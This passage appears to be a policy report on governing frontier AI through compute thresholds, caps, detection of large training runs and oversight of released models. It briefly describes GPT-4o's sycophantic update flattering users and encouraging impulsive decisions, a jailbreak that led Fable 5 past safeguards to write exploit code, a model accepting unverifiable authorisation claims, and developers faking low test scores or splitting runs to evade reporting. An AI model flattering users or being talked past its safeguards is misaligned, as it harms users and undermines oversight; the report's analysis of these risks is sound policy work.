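A cap removes the regulator's discretion, because no run above the limit may go ahead, however careful the developer is. This avoids the favouritism that a licensing agency might show, but it blocks harmless models along with dangerous ones.

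*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, countries would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Inspectors would track chips and verify how their owners used them, and clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would be monitored.

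These limits are very low by current standards. The hypothetical company's planned run is 90 times the cap. Even Trinity Large, the model with 13 billion active parameters, would have been illegal, since training it took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 16-chip limit leaves smaller clusters unmonitored, which is fairly safe because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. A cluster of 100,000 would reach it in seven hours. Inspectors who knew only that such a cluster existed could easily miss the violation, so they would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing. A low cap on training therefore requires far more surveillance than a notice rule does.

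Nonprofits including Public Citizen have also asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

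In Shavell's comparison, regulation acts before harm and lawsuits after it, but this suit seeks an order that would act beforehand, like a ban. The order would normally bind only the companies sued, so competitors elsewhere could continue. The court would also have to define which models were too advanced to develop, without the technical staff a regulator could employ.

### How outsiders can notice a large run

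Each instrument needs some way to catch a developer who doesn't report. Very large training runs leave several signs. The hypothetical company has to buy or rent its 100,000 specialised chips from somebody. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips need up to about 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A power company will notice a customer of that size, and if the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider will have a contract and a payment record.

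Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 both included measures to record these signs. The executive order called for reports on the location and capacity of large clusters, and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under SB 1047, anyone operating a large cluster would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model and assess whether they intended to train one. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut off those customers' computers, so the developer would not have been the only one with an off switch.

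However, a large cluster is evidence only of capacity, because the chips that train a model can also run existing models for customers, and the building looks much the same from outside in either case. This matters more for a cap than for a notice rule, under which an official can ask how the chips are being used.

Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to notice. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a developer could divide a run into three or four parts and stay below the customer-check threshold at each data centre. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly among four cloud companies, each would handle 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below SB 1047's threshold, and none would have to ask what the customer was doing.

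Executive Order 14110 initially required reports on foreign customers only for models trained on a cluster in "a single datacenter" with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company that split training between two sites could therefore fall outside the definition. An American developer could not avoid its own reporting duty this way, because that duty depended on the total compute used to train the model, regardless of where the computers were. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal removed the single-site condition from its definition of a cluster, but still required a fast network connection between the machines.

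The cluster threshold was also high. At the H100 peak speed that the European Commission uses, 100,000 chips come to 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just short of the line. (Counted at the chip's faster, lower-precision speeds, they would exceed it.)

During training, chips constantly exchange changes to the weights, and distance slows this exchange. When Ball wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether a frontier run could be divided among data centres with different owners, or across different kinds of chips. He still expected progress, because nearly everyone in the field would benefit from it. Large companies want to pool their sites and ease the strain on local power grids, while universities and start-ups want to share the few chips they have.

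How much this weakens oversight depends on the number of sites. Ball describes a project that needs two gigawatts at each of five sites instead of ten gigawatts at one. Two gigawatts is still an enormous load, so all five would be conspicuous. But if the hypothetical company could spread its 100,000 chips over 1,000 sites, each would have 100 chips drawing 70 kilowatts, and neither the power company nor the landlord would have much reason to ask questions.

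An obvious remedy for a handful of sites is for cloud providers to report large customers to one office that adds up their use. That office would need to recognise customers who use several company names, and other countries would need to cooperate. For thousands of small sites, probably only tracking the chips themselves would work. The first premise therefore holds up well for today's largest runs by companies with no reason to hide, but less well for a developer determined to avoid notice.

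### What nobody can know before the run

Oversight before training cannot establish what a model will be able to do. An early draft from the California Legislature nevertheless provided for developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. A developer might honestly make this determination about a model weaker than ones it had already tested, but hardly about the most capable model anyone had ever built.

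Later versions of the bill called this route the "limited duty exemption", and amendments proposed by a California State Assembly committee removed it. The bill as passed required a testing procedure before the training run, and test results only once there was a model to test.

The EU still allows some prediction, since a developer that disputes its classification can submit forecast scores. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. These are all more informative than a compute figure, but the forecast comes from a company that would benefit from low scores, and the Commission has no model of its own to check it against.

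Outsiders know even less than the developer about what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Ball asks how a cloud provider is supposed to judge the "potential capabilities" of a customer's model at that stage, and doubts that even the developer would necessarily know. A notice reporting 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP would look the same whether the model turned out to be useful only for harmless translation or highly capable of breaking into computers. Executive Order 14110 made one attempt to account for more than the size of the run, by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That works where the training data reveal the danger in advance, but a general-purpose model's data are too varied to do so.

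## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

A notice that contains little more than the size of a planned training run helps a regulator only if size predicts danger. For that to be true, more training compute has to make a model more capable in general, general capability has to bring dangerous skills such as breaking into computers, and those skills have to lead to harm.

Compute can be a weak predictor of harm even when every link between them is strong. Suppose the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, and that whatever disturbs one link is unrelated to what disturbs the others. The correlation between compute and harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Squaring that shows that compute accounts for only about a quarter of the differences in harm. The figures are invented, but Heim and Koessler reason the same way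 and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", though they still recommend using it.

### Why use a crude measure

Defenders of using compute argue that a regulator has to choose which projects to look at before better measures exist, when there is no model to test and no users to count. Compute is simple to calculate even at that stage, and a cloud provider can check it.

Training compute is also hard to fake, because with a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. A developer could more easily fake a test score by training a model to do badly on one test while keeping the underlying skill.

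Other regulators also use crude first filters. Heim and Koessler mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms don't become harmful at exactly that size, but users are easy to count, and the threshold excludes most of the websites that don't matter.

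Critics doubt that compute is good enough even for this. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls compute thresholds written into law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a third camp, which would accept compute only alongside measures closer to the risk. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the evidence differs a great deal across the links between training compute and dangerous capability.

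### From compute to general capability

Researchers who train models of different sizes find that as compute grows, a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve. Such regularities are called scaling laws. Lower loss usually means better performance on useful tasks, although some skills appear quite suddenly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks.

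The largest recent comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates their training compute to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

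Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but it accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best ones. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed all other factors.

Differences in method were large among models below the top. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, allowing for size and release period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. By the same formula, if the inefficient model scored 50%, an efficient one trained with the same compute would score about 78%, and a regulator who knew only the compute could not tell them apart.

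The 80–90% figure for the best models needs some caution because it mostly describes the frontier before the shift to reasoning models, which are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The top model in the last part of the data is GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025. OpenAI already had smaller reasoning models that did better on many tests, but the data apparently left out the strongest of them.

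Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did include reasoning models. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, gets 2.65. For models trained with the same methods, they modelled capability as

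C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. The estimate is rough because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each.

On this scale, o4-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scores 2.47, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The gap of 0.38 is about the gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. A regulator who ranked the two models by size would have put them in the wrong order.

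Better methods also account for more of the improvement on this scale than in the 809-model comparison. The best available model improved by about 0.55 a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that 0.30 of this would have happened with no increase in compute. Compute and general capability are linked, but much more closely within one generation of methods than across several.

### What the count leaves out

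In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind argue that total training compute has become a steadily worse guide to capability, and their main evidence is reasoning models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide.

OpenAI's o1-high is a reasoning model that was probably built on GPT-4o, an ordinary model. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

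The comparison is a little weaker because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and because o1-high also uses more compute on each answer, so training doesn't explain all of the improvement. The article has a clearer example in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose starting model is known. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

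A legal count would include that training, but would treat each operation as equal to one of pre-training. Other sources of capability may not enter the count at all:

| Source of capability | How it works | Does a legal count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems in steps | Yes, at the same weight as pre-training |
| Distillation | A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a strong "teacher" | Usually only the student's own training |
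| Synthetic data | Existing models write or improve the training text | Yes in the EU, no under Executive Order 14110 |
| Reward models | A separate model grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Tools | Software lets the model search, run code or use other programs | No |
| Compute spent at use | The model works longer on a question or tries it several times | No |

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training compute would treat such a project as small, even though the teacher's training may have used an enormous amount. Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pre-training, although phi-4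 is an extreme case.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly, so improving the reward model improves the model being trained. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. Tools and compute used when running a model take effect after training, when any count of training compute is already final. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold imposes a duty based on the compute spent running a model.

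A count of training compute also leaves out most of the compute a developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A competitor who learns from that research could build a similar model for a fraction of what the first one cost.

Heim and Koessler knew in 2024 that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and they suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. But they thought it unlikely that such methods would let a model match others pre-trained with several orders of magnitude more compute. That view has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training reduced the pre-training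 compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, which is within their range. However, neither the American nor the European threshold explicitly includes such a margin.

Part of the problem may also correct itself. Reasoning training used little compute when it was new, so it barely added to the totals. Its compute then grew about tenfold every three to five months, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would soon make up a large share of total training compute. A threshold would capture this growth only if it counted post-training, and Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training.

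The article says that the highest capabilities will probably continue to appear where developers use the most compute, and that a compute threshold could still show which models deserve scrutiny. It recommends research into better measures, combining compute with tests, and more attention to how people use AI and which organisations build it.

### From general capability to dangerous capability

The skills that make a model useful often make it dangerous too. A model that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit, and a model that can plan a long experiment can help with a harmful one. If all skills improve together, a general capability score is a reasonable guide to the dangerous ones.

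The single score from Ho and colleagues predicts a model's "time horizon" well, with an R² of 0.85. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It matters for danger because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. Their two formulas together imply that ten times the compute should make the time horizon about four times as long if methods stay the same. Given the spread in their estimates of k, the multiple could be anywhere from about three to five and a half.

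Still, a time horizon does not measure skill at hacking or biology, and individual skills can diverge from the general score. GPT-4.5 has a higher general score than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it used more compute. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was the worse of the two at coding. Coding is probably the ordinary skill closest to hacking.

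The ranking of the newest models also depends on which skill is measured. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Claude led by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. These gaps are small, and both models would count as frontier models on any measure. The gaps would therefore hardly affect which models a regulator chose to test, but they would matter if it tried to rank models by danger.

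Specialised models are harder to assess by training compute. Programs that predict protein structure, for example, generally take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools at all. They note that data quality matters much more for these models and that researchers have not established good scaling laws for them. A general threshold would miss them, and one low enough to include them would apply to a great many laboratories.

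### From dangerous capability to harm

Two equally capable models can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people want to misuse them, how competent those people are, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. If banks and hospitals use a model to find and repair their own weaknesses first, its hacking ability may reduce the number of successful attacks. More capable models also tend to make fewer mistakes, but people trust them with more important work, so each mistake can do more harm. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

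Some harms don't need a capable model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined campaigns that rely on volume, such as flooding people with synthetic images, text and cloned voices, and found that they need less compute than existing limits allow. Lowering the limits would not help much. One biomedical experiment in the study used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit that stopped such a campaign would also stop the experiment.

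This is the weakest of the three links, but its weakness is a poor argument for waiting until a model exists, because a capability test also doesn't show who will misuse a model or how well their victims will be protected. Waiting helps here only if the regulator also learns something about how people will use the model.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every h months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will, after t months, take

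10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a requirement of 10^26 operations falls to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years. A law with a threshold still set at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

The 8-month value is an older estimate from Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two others that come to 6 and 7.5 months. More recent work mostly suggests a faster decline. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, counting post-training, which makes h about 3.6 months. Its author, Anson Ho, gave an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, which corresponds to an h between 2.1 and 12 months.

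Other estimates are more extreme in both directions. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a rate of only 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay fixed. MIRI, which proposed the 10^24 cap, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the smallest model to reach each level of capability.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | h in months | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after two years |
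|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 17.7 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 | 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.0 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The estimates in the last column span a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they measure different things. Better training data counts as progress in some estimates but not in others, and it may be the larger part of the total. There is also little data, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use and most tests become too easy within a few years.

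If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, matching the hypothetical company's run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 100,000 chips 26 days, would need only 1,000 chips for the same 26 days two years later. An order that small is much easier to overlook. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the endpoint of this trend, where a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing AI through compute becomes infeasible. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the formula held all the way down, that would be enough to match a 10^26 FLOP run today after a little under four years of progress at Epoch AI's central rate, or about 13 years at the slow end of its range.

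*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the gains in training efficiency it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help large runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a developer with few chips benefits much less than the average yearly gains suggest.

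But that result comes from experiments on very small models and leaves out distillation and better data, which are especially useful to developers with few chips. Whatever the cause, small models have clearly become more capable quickly. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models from major developers that could reach a fixed, fairly low score. The compute needed to reach that score fell about sixfold a year, or 50-fold between January 2023 and the end of their data in March 2025.

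Regulators could lower the threshold over time to keep up with efficiency gains, but there are also reasons to raise it. Overseeing models of a certain size becomes less useful as people learn that they do little harm, and defences against a given capability may improve. Cheaper training also brings smaller organisations above any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. They also discuss thresholds that move automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

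A moving threshold of that kind would follow the frontier and give an early look at new dangers, but it would not contain known ones. If a frontier model can help a novice make a biological weapon, smaller models will soon be able to do so too, and by then the threshold will have risen further above them.

Some companies account for better training methods by using "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become. In principle, this would remove the drift, but the multiplier has to come from tests of the finished model, and publishing it could reveal a company's technical secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

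### Models caught and models missed

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models exceed each threshold. Epoch AI publicly lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the real number by December 2026 must be higher.

The best available figures for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP are projections. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was probably the first model above that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These totals count only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it would count as one. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

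Many of the training compute figures for individual models are rough estimates. When a company doesn't publish a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. On models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The method also assumes that compute predicts capability, which is the same assumption a compute threshold relies on. Compute is hard to check without access to company or cloud records, though a regulator with that access may find it easy.

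Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, was trained with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, according to its developer. Epoch AI uses it as one of three reference points for the weakest performance to expect from models above that amount of compute. Under the European threshold, Inflection-2 would be presumed to pose a systemic risk, although it is hard to see how it could give an attacker anything new now that far more capable models are available to anyone.

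o4-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, given its small size, but its high setting scored well above GPT-4.5 on the combined scale. A rule based only on compute would therefore have required testing of Inflection-2 but not of o4-mini, a much stronger model.

The higher American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may have missed a more important model, GPT-5. It was the most capable model on the combined scale when it came out in August 2025, and it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The institute's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold. But the estimate is rough, and Epoch AI has also suggested that GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much to train as Grok 4, which would imply a much larger training run.

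Lowering the compute threshold catches more dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and described a threshold of 10^24 as very cautious, because it would cover many models that turned out to be harmless. In the EU, the Commission can partly make up for missed models by classifying a model below its threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users, but only if someone notices the model.

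### Good enough to test, or good enough to forbid

Whether these errors are tolerable depends on what happens to a model that exceeds the compute threshold. Suppose one in fifty runs above the threshold would produce a dangerous model, which would do $100 billion of harm if nobody intervened. The expected harm per run is then $2 billion. If testing a model costs $5 million, it pays for itself by preventing one four-hundredth of that harm.

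Forbidding the run prevents all of the harm but also deprives society of the model. If the average model is worth $1 billion, a ban is better than doing nothing, but it only beats testing if the tests and the safeguards that follow from them would prevent less than about half of the harm.

Suppose instead that compute predicts danger less well, and only one run in 500 is dangerous. The expected harm falls to $200 million a run. Testing is still worthwhile if it prevents at least a fortieth of that harm, but a ban now costs five times as much as it saves. The same threshold can therefore justify testing models without justifying a ban on them.

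The result changes again if the harm is large enough. If each dangerous model would cause $10 trillion of harm, a ban beats testing even when only one model in 500 is dangerous, unless testing prevents about 95% of the harm. This is roughly why people who expect human extinction can favour a very low cap while admitting that most of the models it blocks would be harmless. For them, the accuracy of the threshold matters less than how reliable tests and control of the finished model are.

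Using compute only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a model turns out to be weak, its developer could relax security again, whereas a developer forbidden to train a model would have no model with which to show that the decision was wrong.

A ban would also make compute a worse guide to capability than it is now. The models in these studies came from developers who mostly had no reason to keep their counted compute down, and a notification requirement would give them little reason to do so. A ban would give every developer below the limit a strong reason to rely on distillation, tools and inference compute, which the count tends to miss. Its drafters would have to count those sources as well, or set the limit low enough to allow for them.

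## Oversight of finished models

Once a model exists, testers can assess its abilities by giving it tasks instead of guessing them from the amount of compute used to train it. The developer can also decide who may use it and for what. A release decision can therefore be much more specific than a training permit, which is either granted or refused.

### From test results to release

The hypothetical company has trained its 500-billion-parameter model and wants to sell access to it. It first runs capability evaluations. If it set thresholds in advance, it should only need to compare the model's scores with them.

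In practice, that comparison takes a lot of judgement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it had people use the model on hard scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task said they couldn't have finished it in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the weaker Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

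Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have counted as reaching it. That is a reasonable complaint. If a company doesn't name the number in advance, it interprets the results after seeing them, when it has a model ready to sell. (Whether the tests measure danger accurately in the first place is a separate problem.)

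Next, the company chooses safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and review past use for signs of misuse. It can also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes combining all three and states that none is perfect alone. Test results help the company choose, because a model that is dangerously good at hacking but poor at chemistry needs strict filters only for hacking.

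Outsiders review a model before release if the company wants them to or a rule requires it. For Mythos 5.2, the outside testers included METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such reviewers have less to gain from a release than the company does, but they usually only advise. A few days before the launch, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and perhaps as much as 3-fold. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have treated one of its autonomy thresholds as crossed. Anthropic decided otherwise, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

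The company then has to decide how many people get access at first. Suppose one session in 100,000 leads to serious trouble, and the company needs three days after the first case to notice it and withdraw the model. The company can expect 0.3 further cases in that time if it starts with a small group that runs 10,000 sessions a day, compared with 3,000 if it opens the model to everyone at 100 million sessions a day.

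A limited release is better at limiting the damage from a fault than at showing that there is none, because a small trial is slow to find rare faults. If a fault appears about once in 100,000 sessions, a trial with 10,000 sessions a day takes ten days on average to produce the first case, and has about an even chance of producing none in a week.

A company has to keep monitoring a model after releasing it. Users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic expects them to find some for every model. It invites security researchers to report jailbreaks so that it can fix the serious ones before criminals use them. Depending on what it finds, a company can adjust a filter, cut off certain users or withdraw the model.

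### One model under two names

The best current example of a finely graded release is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access through two verification programmes.

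A rule about training compute could not treat Mythos and Fable differently, because they come from the same training. A compute cap low enough to keep hackers from using Mythos would also have prevented everyone else from using Fable.

The safeguards still get in the way of ordinary users. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it redirected Fable 5 requests flagged as risky to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected under 5% of sessions on average. The company had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

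Suppose that attackers are behind 100 of every million sessions and that the classifiers interrupt 50,000. At least 499 of every 500 interruptions would then affect someone harmless, which is crude filtering by most standards. But the other 950,000 sessions would go ahead with the full model, and the interrupted users would still get an answer from a weaker one, whereas a ban on the training run would have denied the model to all million.

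Giving different users different safeguards works only if the company knows who they are. The model itself is poorly suited to checking this. In the system card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. So the company has to check users before giving them access, and some facts about them are hard to check, as Anthropic found in June.

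The arrangement also relies on Anthropic keeping the weights to itself. The classifiers are separate programs from the model, so a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can reverse a release within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025. By its own account, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

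The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The sycophancy became obvious only when very large numbers of people used the model, which is a reason to make sure that a release can be reversed.

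The episode is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities. Users could see the flattery and complained about it in public, whereas someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack has every reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also withdrew the update voluntarily, which was easy because it had an earlier version ready to restore.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was far more disruptive. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government applied export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

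Most users waited until 1 July for access. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. A senior official gave a different reason for the controls, saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the government's concerns and damaged its trust in the company (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

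If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented very little, since an attacker could have used another model. But that comparison took more than two weeks of review, and the government acted within three days of release. Suspending a model while someone checks is sensible if the suspension is brief and narrow. This one lasted nearly three weeks and affected many more people than the order targeted.

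Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify switching off a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would add little to what existing tools can do. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. All of them would be judged by it, so a government would be wise to do some of the scoring itself.

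Withdrawing a model, even quickly, does not undo the effects it has already had. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, a person who had quit a job with the model's encouragement did not get the job back. An attacker who has used a model to find a vulnerability still knows about it after the withdrawal, and the only remedy is to repair the software. Models that other developers have already distilled from the withdrawn one also keep working.

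Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to depend on a model, much as Collingridge found with cars. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Nobody claimed that GPT-4o was an emergency, and a company would presumably keep a model withdrawn if it were helping people build weapons. In less clear cases, though, the risk of angering customers gives a company a reason to delay withdrawal.

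### When duties begin, who judges and what can be stopped

In all these cases the company or the government had to decide quickly, and the rules for such decisions differ greatly. The first three rows below cover enacted laws and company commitments, and the rest cover proposals.

| Rule | When the duty begins | Who judges the model | What can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In California, a report on each new model is due by its release | The developer | Nothing directly, though the state can fine the company |
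| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A report is due before the model goes on the EU market | The developer, then the European Commission | Sale in the EU, once the Commission has serious concerns |
| US testing framework and September accord | When a company volunteers a model; by fixed dates for auditors and controls | Federal agencies; company boards and auditors | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | When a model enters the regulator's evaluation scheme | Independent evaluators and a federal regulator | A model the government finds dangerous |
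| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent evaluators and a federal regulator | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Release, or any model in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | When an evaluator or the government finds a risk | A federal court | Release or use, if a catastrophe is imminent |

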